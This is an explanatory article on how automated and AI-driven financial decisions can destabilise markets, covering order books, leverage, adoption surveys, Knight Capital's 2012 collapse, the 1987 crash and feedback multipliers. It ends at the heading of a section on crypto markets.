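# How automated financial decisions can destabilise markets and change the conditions they depend on

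## Automated decisions in finance and how markets absorb them

Automated financial decisions are those that computer programs make with little or no human review of each case, such as whether to buy, sell, quote a price, lend or move money. Programs that trade shares thousands of times a day make such decisions, as do credit models that reject loan applications. Banks, funds and brokers have used these programs for decades, mostly for routine tasks. The programs can still destabilise a market, because a decision to trade changes the price that everyone else sees, and other programs and people then act on that price. How far the price moves depends on how much buying or selling the market can absorb at that moment.

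### How an order moves a price

On most exchanges the answer lies in the order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell one share, each with a price and a quantity. Suppose the book for a share looks like this:

| Offers to buy | Price | Offers to sell | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 shares | £9.99 | 300 shares | £10.01 |
| 400 shares | £9.98 | 400 shares | £10.02 |
| 500 shares | £9.90 | 500 shares | £10.10 |
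| 1,000 shares | £9.60 | 1,000 shares | £10.40 |

Someone who wants to sell 200 shares at once gets £9.99 for each, and the best buying price stays where it was. Suppose a fund instead sends an order to sell 1,500 shares immediately, at whatever price they fetch. The exchange matches the order with the highest offers to buy first: 300 shares go at £9.99, 400 at £9.98, 500 at £9.90 and the last 300 at £9.60. The fund receives £14,819, or about £9.88 a share. The best remaining offer to buy is now £9.60, which is 3.9% lower than before, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

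Price impact is how far an order of a given size moves the price. In this order book, it grows faster than the order does. Selling 300 shares lowers the best buying price by 1p, while selling 1,200, four times as many, lowers it by 39p. Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and it can vanish even if the order stays the same. If every quantity in the table were halved, the book would hold offers to buy only 1,100 shares. The fund's order would use them all up, leaving 400 shares with no buyer at any price.

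Many of the offers in a typical book come from market makers, which are traders, now usually programs, that continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker that buys at £9.99 and sells at £10.01 earns 2p a share. It loses money when the price falls while it is holding shares, or when sellers have information it lacks, so it protects itself by quoting lower prices, offering smaller quantities or cancelling its offers. After the fund's sale, market makers that still value the share at about £10 have a good reason to post new offers near that price. Those offers close the gap, perhaps within seconds, and the market has absorbed the sale. If market makers suspect that the seller had bad news, they wait, and £9.60 remains the latest price that every other program reads.

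### Leverage and margin calls

Some investors can ignore a price of £9.60 and keep their shares, but others can't because they are leveraged, meaning they bought with borrowed money. For example, a fund with £100 million of its own might borrow £400 million and hold £500 million of shares. Its lender requires the fund's own stake, the margin, to be at least 20% of the shares' value. If the shares then fall by 4%, about as much as in the example above, they are worth £480 million. The fund still owes £400 million, so its stake has shrunk to £80 million, or 16.7% of the shares' value.

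The lender now makes a margin call, a demand that the fund restore the 20%. The fund can pay in £16 million of cash. If it has no cash, it must sell £80 million of shares, four times its £20 million loss, and use the proceeds to repay debt. In general, a fund that must keep its leverage (the ratio of its assets to its own money) at L, here 5, must sell L − 1 times its loss. Those sales also go into an order book.

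This happens in real markets with or without AI. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites market intelligence that hedge funds cutting their leverage helped push up yields on French government bonds, meaning the bonds' prices fell. Little of the trouble spread to other markets, including UK government bonds.

### Four kinds of decision system

The simplest programs follow fixed rules that a person wrote in advance, such as selling if the price drops below £9.50 or making a margin call if the borrower's stake falls under 20%. Execution programs are a common example in trading. When a fund manager decides to sell a large holding, the program splits the order into slices and sells them over the day, in proportion to how much other people usually trade at each hour. Selling the 1,500 shares above in ten slices of 150 would give the order book time to refill. Fixed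 rules also set most risk limits. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets (those in which banks, funds and other professionals deal), describes caps on order size, price and total position. Every order has to pass these checks before it reaches the market, and the checks are separate from any AI that the firm uses.

Statistical models estimate something unknown from past data, and a rule then turns the estimate into a decision. In lending, the classic use, a model uses the records of earlier borrowers to estimate the probability p that an applicant will default. If the lender earns £80 on a loan that is repaid and loses £600 on one that goes bad, lending is profitable on average when 80(1 − p) is greater than 600p, that is, when p is below about 11.8%. The decision has the same form whether the model is a simple regression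 or a large neural network. In trading, such models forecast prices, volumes and liquidity. FMSB found that practitioners mention this use of AI more often than any other, with the forecasts feeding a larger trading system rather than trading directly.

A reinforcement learning program gets no list of correct answers. It tries actions, receives a reward (usually profit) and shifts towards whatever has paid. Q-learning, a simple form, keeps a running value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and after each try updates it:

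Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just earned, s′ is the new situation, and the "max" term is the value of the best action available there. The number γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets how fast the program learns. Suppose the value of quoting a wide gap between buying and selling prices is £10, the program tries it and earns £20, and nothing later depends on the choice. With α at 0.1, the value rises to £11. After thousands of such steps, the program has a trading policy that nobody wrote. Firms use reinforcement learning to time orders and make small adjustments to the prices they quote to clients.

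An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with tools and permission to act. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes a service that the American broker Robinhood launched in May 2026. The customer links an agent to a separate investment account, where it can read balances, positions and past orders, and buy and sell shares on its own. The model receives the customer's instruction ("buy more if the price drops", say) and the account data as text, and produces a next step, such as fetching a price or placing an order. Ordinary software carries out that step and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces another. Because the instruction is in plain English, it leaves far more open to interpretation than a fixed rule does, and the same words can lead to different trades on different days.

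One trading system can combine all four. FMSB describes a hypothetical currency dealer whose language model turns news and central bank statements into a numerical measure of market mood. Statistical models combine that measure with market data to predict prices, reinforcement learning helps to set the dealer's quotes and time its trades, and fixed limits check the result. The language model only supplies the measure of mood because it is too slow for the later steps.

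Outside trading, lenders rely mainly on statistical models and fixed cut-offs. Customers' money moves mostly on fixed rules, such as standing orders, with statistical models used to detect fraud. LLM agents are only beginning to be used in these areas. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, thinks agents can already manage payments and investments and deal with other agents. But in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that shoppers and merchants had so far mainly taken recommendations from agents and carried out the transactions themselves.

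### How far adoption has gone

The most detailed recent count is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank and the FCA published together on 26 October. It drew answers from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full version with its questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results by level of autonomy:

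| What the agents do | Share of full-survey firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make and carry out | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy: a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can appear in several rows. Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. The 80% is also an imperfect guide to activity in markets, because the most common agents were for office productivity and writing software. No more than 9% of firms let agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within the coming year.

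These are shares of the firms that answered. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results don't describe the whole sector, and that comparisons with the 2024 survey are shaky because the questions and respondents changed. Counting firms also gives each one the same weight, however much it affects market stability. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the ten respondents with the most AI ran 43% of all the systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms rated highly important. The 2% with broadly autonomous agents were two firms. That figure would badly understate how much those agents matter to prices if one of the firms were a big market maker, and overstate it if both were small.

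Worldwide figures are rougher. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents. The gap between this and the British figure of 80% is probably due partly to who answered and what they counted as an agent.

### Algorithmic trading and autonomous AI

Programs are also said to handle 60–70% of share trading volume, a much larger figure. Such figures count algorithmic trading, meaning any trade in which a program chose the timing, price, size or venue of the order. If a pension fund manager decides to sell a million shares and uses an execution program to place the orders, every resulting trade counts as algorithmic, even though a person made the decision and the program may use no machine learning. Trades by a market maker that runs on fixed rules count too. The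 figures measure how much trading passes through software, which matters a good deal for speed, but not how much of that software learns from data or is an LLM agent. The flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, happened years before LLM agents existed.

In February 2026, FMSB wrote that trading systems without human supervision, and autonomous interaction between one AI and another, were "not yet a reality in financial markets", and that it knew of no generative AI in direct trading applications. FMSB drew on discussions with practitioners at its member firms, so it had good access, but also an interest in a reassuring answer. "Human supervision" here means that people oversee the system and can intervene, not that they approve each trade, so a supervised program may trade many times before anyone reacts. Programs at different firms already respond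 to one another through the prices in the order book, but FMSB had not seen AI doing so with wide discretion and no human supervision.

Later evidence on wholesale markets is mostly consistent with this. Breeden said in June that trading firms mainly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The October survey's results were similar. In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, still judged that agents had only limited use in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

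Retail investing has moved faster. At the end of September, Robinhood began offering built-in trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Fortune). Customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and can have it check the market each morning and trade when certain conditions hold, or run a strategy overnight. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through the more technical version released in May. Other firms, including eToro and Coinbase, also let customers connect their own agents.

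So generative AI now places orders in real markets, which FMSB's review of wholesale trading did not cover, but it is harder to say how much it trades. Robinhood says agents on its platform make nearly 30 million transactions a day, or about 200 for each of those 150,000 accounts. That seems high for completed trades, and the total may include other requests that agents send to the platform, since Roberts does not define a transaction. He mentions agents moving together into or out of an asset only as a hypothetical. He also does not report how many customers have switched on the option that makes an agent ask before it trades, so it is unclear how much of this trading is autonomous in FMSB's sense.

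## What separates a systemic failure from an isolated error

If a retail trading agent misreads its instructions and buys the wrong share, its owner may lose money, but hardly anyone else will notice. This is an isolated error, which is a wrong decision whose losses stay with the firm or customer that made it and its direct counterparties (those on the other side of its trades and loans). A decision is wrong if the firm or customer would have rejected it on the information available at the time. If a lender accepts a 5% chance of default at a good price and one borrower fails to repay, the lender has had bad luck but hasn't made an error.

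A failure is systemic if it impairs a market or the wider financial system, whether or not any single decision was wrong. A market is impaired when people can't do what they normally use it for, such as selling shares or borrowing, or can do it only at a much higher cost.

Officials usually use a stricter definition. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the IMF, BIS and FSB wrote for the G20 governments after the 2008 crisis, also requires that the disruption could seriously harm the real economy, meaning output, jobs and spending. The looser definition includes short breakdowns of a single market, such as the flash crash of 2010, that the official one would probably exclude. The line is blurred under either definition. The guidance advises against sorting firms and markets into systemic and non-systemic, because the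 same failure can do little harm in a calm year and a lot in a bad one.

### Three routes to a systemic failure

The most familiar kind of systemic failure starts with one firm's mistake. The damage spreads to others when the firm can't pay what it owes, its trades move prices that other firms act on, or it stops providing a service they need.

A market can also break down when each firm does something sensible given its own position, because they all do it together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study of AI agents in settings such as electricity grids, points out that a system can behave badly even when every component behaves well.

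Automated decisions can also cause systemic failure more slowly, by changing the conditions that later decisions rely on. Take the lender from the previous section, which earns £80 on a loan that is repaid and loses £600 on one that goes bad. Suppose its model puts the chance of default at 5%, so the lender makes an average of £46 per loan. That figure comes from records of years when borrowers in difficulty could usually refinance with another lender, and it was correct for those conditions. If every lender then adopts a similar model that rejects these borrowers, they can no longer refinance and more of them default. If the default rate rises to 15%, the lender loses an average of £22 per loan, because widespread use of the models has removed the refinancing that kept defaults low.

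Something similar could happen in trading. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which firms retrain their AI systems on prices that the systems' earlier predictions have moved.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its collapse is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order setting out the findings against the firm by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

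Knight sent many of its orders through a program called SMARS, which took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to track when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

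In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg, an old function, and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines how the program treats an order. A technician then missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the new code. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody did. The same flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

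From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending it huge numbers of orders. Staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made things worse because Power Peg then started on those servers too.

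In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had sold short, or sold shares it didn't own, worth about $3.15 billion. The account that collected the stray trades had a limit of $2 million, but no software applied that limit to outgoing orders. Getting rid of the positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

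Knight Capital lost $440 million to a trading glitch, far more than the $289 million of revenue it had earned in the previous quarter, according to Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*. Its shares lost about three quarters of their value in two days. A group of investors then put in $400 million in exchange for a 73% stake, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012). Within a year Knight had merged with a rival, Getco.

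The market carried on, for several reasons. Much of the money Knight lost went to other traders, because Knight had bought at prices it had pushed up and then sold at lower ones. Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades, but the SEC kept to its existing rules, which allow this only when a price is far out of line. Financial Planning's *Schapiro: No "Concrete Plan" to Alter Erroneous Trade Rules* quotes Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, as seeing no good reason to "socialize the losses". The loss therefore stayed with Knight's shareholders. Knight's purchases and short sales were also nearly equal in value, so they pushed some shares up and others down but had little effect on the market as a whole.

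Other firms could also do Knight's job. The New York Stock Exchange moved Knight's market-making duties in more than 500 shares to Getco for about a week, and big customers such as Vanguard sent their orders elsewhere, though an industry consultant told Popper that smaller brokers might struggle to replace Knight at once. Knight's share of market making in Apple stock fell from 20% before the accident to 2% two days after it, then returned to above 19% by the following week. The IMF, BIS and FSB use substitutability, meaning how easily other firms can take over a firm's work, as one of their three main criteria for systemic importance, along with size and how closely a firm is connected to others.

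Knight's error did affect other investors. In 37 of the shares, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so some investors paid too much and others got a bargain. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) found that shares in which Knight built up large positions moved by about 4% and took a day to return to normal. Large investors' costs of trading those shares stayed higher for more than a week. *Option Spreads and the Uncertain Cost of Equity Liquidity* (Linn and Kapadia, 2019) found that the gap between buying and selling prices for options on the affected shares widened by up to a third.

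By the official definition, Knight's was not a systemic failure. By the looser one, it impaired the market only briefly and only in some dozens of shares. *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial Crash* (2012), by the campaign group Better Markets, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from the time that, according to experts, Knight's loss of capital worried regulators more than the flash crash had. The damage might have spread further if several market makers had been short of money that week, because Getco might have had no capacity to spare and investors might not have come forward with $400 million.

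### The Lyft typing error

On 13 February 2024 the American taxi-app company Lyft announced that it expected one of its profit margins to rise by 500 basis points, or 5 percentage points, over the year. The correct figure was 50 basis points, but someone had typed an extra zero. The announcement came out at 4:05 p.m., after the main market had closed, and Lyft's shares rose 67% within half an hour (Claims Journal, 2024). Lyft's finance chief gave the correct number on a call with analysts 42 minutes after the announcement (Bloomberg Law, *Lyft Beats Investor Lawsuit Over Typo in Company Press Release*, 2025). By 8 p.m. the price was roughly back where it had started (Mufarech, *Lyft's monumental 'clerical error' in a press release sent its shares soaring*, 2024).

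Trading programs probably did much of the buying, since they can read an announcement and place an order well before a person finishes the first paragraph. But Ott (2024), in *One too many zeros*, says only that the error "appears to have" triggered them, and nobody seems to have published the trading records that would show whether it did.

The Lyft case doesn't fit either definition well, because the error reached many people but left the market intact. A person made the original error, and it was not isolated, since most of the losses fell on investors who bought at the top and were not Lyft's counterparties in any ordinary sense. But the market in Lyft shares was still working, as buyers reacted to what looked like excellent news and stopped when the news turned out to be false.

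Meng and Chen instead cite the episode as an example of how programs that respond alike can turn a small shock into a large price move. But a fivefold or tenfold change in expected profit growth is not a small shock to anyone who believes it. They are right that the jump was large and that a more varied group of buyers might have included more who doubted the figure. However, the price rise did not keep itself going. If the jump had forced investors who were short of Lyft to buy shares at any price, and their buying had pushed the price up further, correcting the typing error might not have been enough to stop the rise.

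### A thousand prudent funds

Somebody made a mistake at Knight and Lyft, but a market can be unstable even when nobody does. Suppose a thousand funds each own a million shares of the same company and follow the same rule, which is to sell everything if the holding has lost 5%. They bought at different times, at prices between about £89 and £100, so the prices that trigger their sales are spaced 1p apart between £95 and £85. Each fund's sale lowers the market price by 2p and, for simplicity, no new buyers arrive.

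Before adopting the rule, a fund tests it on past prices, allowing for the 2p that its own sale would take off the price. In the test, the rule limits the loss to about 5.02%, even in years when the share fell by 30%. An inspector who visited all thousand funds would find that each had a sensible, properly tested rule.

Now minor bad news brings the price down to £95. The first fund sells, and the price drops to £94.98. That is low enough to make two more funds sell, which takes the price to £94.94 and makes another four sell. The selling continues until all thousand have sold and the price is £75. The last fund, which had planned to sell at about £85, gets roughly £75 and loses 16% instead of 5%.

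The result depends on how many funds use the rule:

| Funds using the rule | Gap between their selling prices | What one sale sets off | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10p | No further sales | £94.98 |
| 400 | 2.5p | No further sales | £94.98 |
| 500 | 2p | One more sale each time | £85 |
| 1,000 | 1p | Two more sales each time | £75 |

The rule is harmless when 400 funds use it but dangerous when 500 do, even though no fund has changed its own behaviour. The danger depends on how the gap between the funds' selling prices compares with how far one sale moves the market price. No fund can work this out from its own records, because it doesn't know the others' selling prices. Testing the rule on past prices can't reveal the problem either, because few funds used the rule at the time.

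In a real market, bargain hunters would probably step in well before £75, and the switch from safe to dangerous would be less sharp. Replacing the funds' fixed rule with the judgement of intelligent traders wouldn't remove the problem, though, and may bring the selling forward. *Liquidity Black Holes* (Morris and Shin, 2004) studies traders who choose for themselves but must get out if their losses reach a certain limit. When the price comes close to those limits, each sale gives the others a stronger reason to sell, as in a bank run, because a trader who expects the rest to sell does better by selling before them.

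### Why no fund pays for the instability

An externality, such as pollution, is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. In the thousand-fund market, the first sale lowers the price by 2p. That costs the seller at most £20,000 on its million shares, but it takes almost £20 million off the value of the other 999 funds' shares. The seller has no reason to include that loss in its calculations, and neither do the other funds when they sell.

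Part of this £20 million is a transfer between investors rather than a loss to society. If a pension scheme pays £75 for shares worth £95, its gain offsets the seller's loss. Society loses when low prices prevent useful activity, for instance when a bank that has lost money on shares cuts its lending to sound businesses, or when a company can't raise money because nobody trusts the market price.

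A fund that understood all this would still have little reason to give up the rule. If it did so alone, it would lose its protection against an ordinary fall, and the other 999 would still be enough to cause the crash. All of them might prefer a market with fewer such rules, but each would rather the others gave theirs up. The IMF, BIS and FSB put the same problem at the centre of their definition. Financial firms have an incentive to balance their own risk and return, but much less to consider how their risks affect everyone else. As a result, according to the BIS's *Systemic risk* (2010), the risk to the whole system is much higher than the sum of the risks individual firms face.

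### AI share prices, cyberattacks and outages

News coverage often groups three other dangers with failures of automated decisions. One is a fall in the shares of AI companies. This danger concerns what investors own rather than how decisions are made. Share prices could fall without any program being involved if investors themselves decided that AI companies were worth half as much. A fall in share prices also isn't systemic in itself. The IMF, BIS and FSB say that even a collapse that makes people poorer and cuts their spending isn't systemic unless it disrupts a financial service, for example by weakening banks until they lend less. The two subjects overlap if automated selling makes such a fall steeper.

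In an AI-assisted cyberattack, somebody sets out to break into a bank, steal from it or shut it down. Such an attack could be systemic, but the cause is an intruder and the remedy is mostly better security. Nobody is attacking the thousand funds. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026) treats malicious use as a separate feature of AI for this reason, though its example involves both an attacker and market behaviour: criminals use AI to persuade investors to buy something and then bet against it, so the harm comes through other people's trading decisions.

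When a technology provider that many banks share has an outage, the decisions that depend on it stop. This is a problem of substitutability, like the one Knight's smaller customers faced, and it would arise even if every model in use made excellent decisions. Automated decisions can add to the problem when programs react to the outage. If market makers all lost their price forecasts at the same moment and withdrew their offers to buy, even traders who had never used the provider would have nobody to sell to.

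### Whether "systemic" only means "large"

Size is one of the three official criteria for a systemic failure, and for an error that spreads, the difference between isolated and systemic is partly one of degree. If Knight had lost $46 billion, the rest of Wall Street would have been affected much more. A sceptic might say that any error becomes systemic if it is large enough, and that the word adds only alarm, but size is only one of the criteria.

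But the size of a loss is often a poor guide to how far the damage spreads. A bank that loses a fortune on a risky investment has not caused a systemic failure if it can absorb the loss. A systemic failure can also have a tiny trigger, as Cecchetti and colleagues note of cases in which many firms are exposed to the same risk. In the thousand-fund market, the trigger was an ordinary piece of bad news rather than an error.

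The distinction also affects where a supervisor should look. The SEC found that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented Knight's accident, and so could a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. Checks like these on individual firms would not help with the thousand funds, because each fund would pass. A supervisor would have to collect the selling prices of all the funds and compare the gaps between them with how far a typical sale moves the price.

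## Selling that causes more selling

Each of the thousand funds in the last example chose its own selling rule, but lenders often set the rule for leveraged investors. If share prices fall by 1%, the leveraged fund in the first section loses £5 million on its £500 million of shares and must sell £20 million of them to bring its leverage back to 5. Its sales push the price down a little further, which causes a second loss, and the fund has to sell again to meet its lender's rule. An amplifying feedback is a loop like this, in which a price move triggers trades that push the price further in the same direction.

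Risk limits inside a bank can have the same effect without any lender. A common one, the value-at-risk limit, caps how much the bank's holdings could lose on an unusually bad day. If the cap is £10 million and a bad day means a 2% fall, the bank can hold £500 million of shares. If prices then swing more and a bad day means a 4% fall, the bank must sell half of those shares, even if it hasn't lost any money. When many banks do this at once, their sales make prices swing more, and the next estimate of a bad day is even worse.

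### Endogenous risk

In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) distinguish risk that comes from outside a system, such as bad economic news, from endogenous risk, which people inside the system create. Endogenous risk appears when people react to events and to each other, and their reactions also change what happens.

Their main example is the Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames in London that opened in June 2000 and closed soon afterwards because it wobbled violently. People push slightly sideways with every step, but in an ordinary crowd the pushes cancel out. The engineers had apparently assumed that a thousand strangers would never walk in step. But when a gust of wind moved the bridge, everyone adjusted their balance at the same moment, which moved it further and made them adjust again. In later tests, the wobble grew only slightly as the number of people on the bridge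 rose to 156, then grew sharply when ten more stepped on.

Danielsson and Shin argue that most risk models treat a market like roulette, where bets don't affect where the ball lands and past spins are a fair guide to future ones. They see a market in a crisis as more like poker. The roulette assumption does little harm on ordinary days, when traders hold different positions and their trades largely cancel out. It fails when many traders hold the same position and have to exit at the same time, which is also when a firm most needs its risk model.

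### The multiplier

Suppose that each 1% fall triggers sales that lower the price by a further k%. An initial fall of 1% then causes a second fall of k%, which causes a third of k × k%, and so on. If T is the total, everything after the first step is k times T, so:

T = 1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 + kT, which gives T = 1/(1 − k)

If k is 0.6, the successive falls are 1%, 0.6%, 0.36%, 0.22% and so on, which add up to 2.5%. If k is 0.9, the falls shrink much more slowly and add up to 10%.

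| k | Total fall after an initial 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 1.4% |
| 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20% |

Raising k from 0.3 to 0.6 adds about one percentage point to the total, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 7.5. At k = 1 each fall is as large as the one before, and the total has no limit. The selling then continues until the sellers have nothing left to sell, new buyers arrive or the exchange stops trading. The thousand-fund market reached this point when 500 funds used the rule, because each sale then caused exactly one more.

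The value of k depends on the size of leveraged investors' holdings, how leveraged they are and how far their sales move the price. Suppose that funds with leverage of 5 hold a total of £50 billion of shares. A 1% fall costs them £500 million and forces them to sell £2 billion. If each £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.3%, k is 0.6. If market makers then quote smaller quantities, so that £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.45%, k rises to 0.9. So k can jump during a crisis even if nobody borrows more, and a value measured in a calm month may be far too low.

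Meng and Chen arrive at the same formula in their model of AI trading, although the feedback in their model comes from the programs' predictions rather than from forced sales. They estimate their equivalent of k at 0.15 to 0.35, which would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. The estimate is rough because they infer how many institutions use AI from how similar the institutions' quarterly holdings have become, and holdings can become similar for other reasons.

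### What keeps k low

The main protection is buyers who wait for low prices. In the example above, suppose these buyers purchase £1 billion of shares for every 1% that the price falls. They absorb half of the £2 billion of forced sales, so k drops from 0.6 to 0.3 and the total fall shrinks from 2.5% to 1.4%. They need spare cash and enough confidence to buy while others are selling.

Lower leverage helps too. With leverage of 3 instead of 5, the funds would have to sell £1 billion after a 1% fall, which also halves k. Funds that keep more margin than their lender requires don't have to sell after a small fall, though they may all reach the limit at once after a large one. Regulators can also relax a rule that is forcing sales. According to Danielsson and Shin, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the UK authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they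 could survive a further 25% fall in share prices.

The crash of 1929 may show how much it can help to have buyers ready and to spread out sales. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimate that forced sales by investors who had bought with borrowed money came to about 265% of an average day's trading. In 1987, portfolio insurance (described below) led to sales of only 67% of an average day's trading. Yet prices fell less in 1929, by about 25%, compared with 32% in 1987. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that the forced selling in 1929 did less damage because people had expected it. Potential buyers had kept money ready, and others worked to spread the sales over several weeks.

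### The crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%, far more than on any day in 1929. The fullest account comes from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), often called the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. The commission had access to trading records from the exchanges and large investors.

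Portfolio insurance was a computer-based service for pension funds and other large investors who wanted to own shares but limit their losses. It imitated a put option, a contract that gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price however far the market falls. A program calculated what proportion of the portfolio should be in cash at each market price, and that proportion rose as prices fell. A typical program called for selling more than 20% of the portfolio's shares after a 10% fall. This worked reasonably well for a single investor in a big market. But it relied on other people being ready to buy, and by October 1987 investors were using it for between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares.

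Most portfolio insurers sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling the shares. Their sales pushed futures prices below share prices. Traders known as index arbitrageurs then bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, so the selling pressure spread to the stock market within minutes.

*A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) cites a *Wall Street Journal* article from 12 October, a week before the crash, reporting fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks".

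Prices began to fall two days later, after the government announced a larger trade deficit than investors had expected and members of Congress proposed ending tax breaks for company takeovers. Portfolio insurers sold futures worth about $530 million on Wednesday, $965 million on Thursday and $2.1 billion on Friday. By then the market was down about 10%. According to the task force, under their programs the insurers should already have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One client learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

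Other traders could predict these sales, and some sold first, hoping to buy the shares back at a lower price. The loop therefore included people who did not have to sell. On Monday portfolio insurers sold futures worth about $4 billion, more than 40% of the day's futures trading excluding market makers. Three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares. Even this was a small fraction of what their programs required.

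Margin calls made things worse. The futures exchange's clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades, collected cash from investors who had lost money before paying those who had gained. Carlson points out that even an investor whose gains and losses cancelled out had to find cash for the losses first. On Tuesday two investment banks waited until late afternoon to receive about $1.5 billion, and false rumours spread that the clearing house was failing.

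Tuesday also provided a rough test of how the portfolio insurers' selling affected prices. At 12:15 p.m. the main futures exchange, in Chicago, suspended trading, which cut most of the insurers off from the market. The Dow rose 125 points in the next 45 minutes. When futures trading restarted just after 1 p.m., the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The test is imperfect because the suspension also removed the very low futures prices that had been frightening buyers of shares. The market finally turned at about 2 p.m., as large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares, in effect becoming the buyers the insurers had counted on. By the evening the promised buybacks exceeded $6 billion.

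### How much the programs caused

The task force said portfolio insurance played a prominent part in the crash, though it also blamed a few mutual funds and the traders who sold ahead of them. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes a similar "cascade theory" as perhaps the most widely held explanation. The economist Fischer Black, whose work on option prices underlies portfolio insurance, noted that the few very large sellers on 19 October all seemed to be following strategies of selling after prices fall.

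Many financial economists thought the sales were far too small to explain the crash. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that insurers sold only 0.2% of the market's total value on the Monday, and doubted that this could lower prices by 20%. They had a stake in the answer, but others without their connection to the product reached similar conclusions. The American programs also don't easily explain the falls in foreign markets. London was down 10% by midday on Monday, before New York had opened, although some American funds were selling there too.

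Kyle and Obizhaeva calculate that portfolio insurance accounts for a price fall of 0.63% if selling 1% of all shares lowers prices by 1%, as many economists assumed. Their own model puts the fall at 16.8%, because it treats the market for the whole index as working through its trades about 225 times faster than the market for a typical smaller share. Selling 5% of one day's trading in the index is therefore like selling 5% of a smaller share's daily trading on each of 225 days, which most people would expect to lower the price.

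In the multiplier, k is the fraction of the total fall that the triggered sales caused. If portfolio insurance caused 16.8 points of a 32% fall, k was about 0.5 and the programs roughly doubled the size of the crash. If it caused 0.63 points, k was about 0.02 and the programs made almost no difference. This calculation treats the rest of the decline as the initial fall, including any part caused by traders trying to sell before the insurers did, so it may understate the feedback.

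The larger estimate fits what happened when futures trading stopped and restarted on Tuesday, and nobody has found news that would explain a fall of that size. But the estimate is uncertain. Kyle, who had worked for the task force, and Obizhaeva based their model on trades in individual shares between 2001 and 2005, and its results for other crashes are mixed. It predicts a 46% fall for 1929, when prices fell 25%, and a 0.6% fall for the flash crash of 2010, when they fell 5%.

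### Crypto markets, 10–11 October 2025

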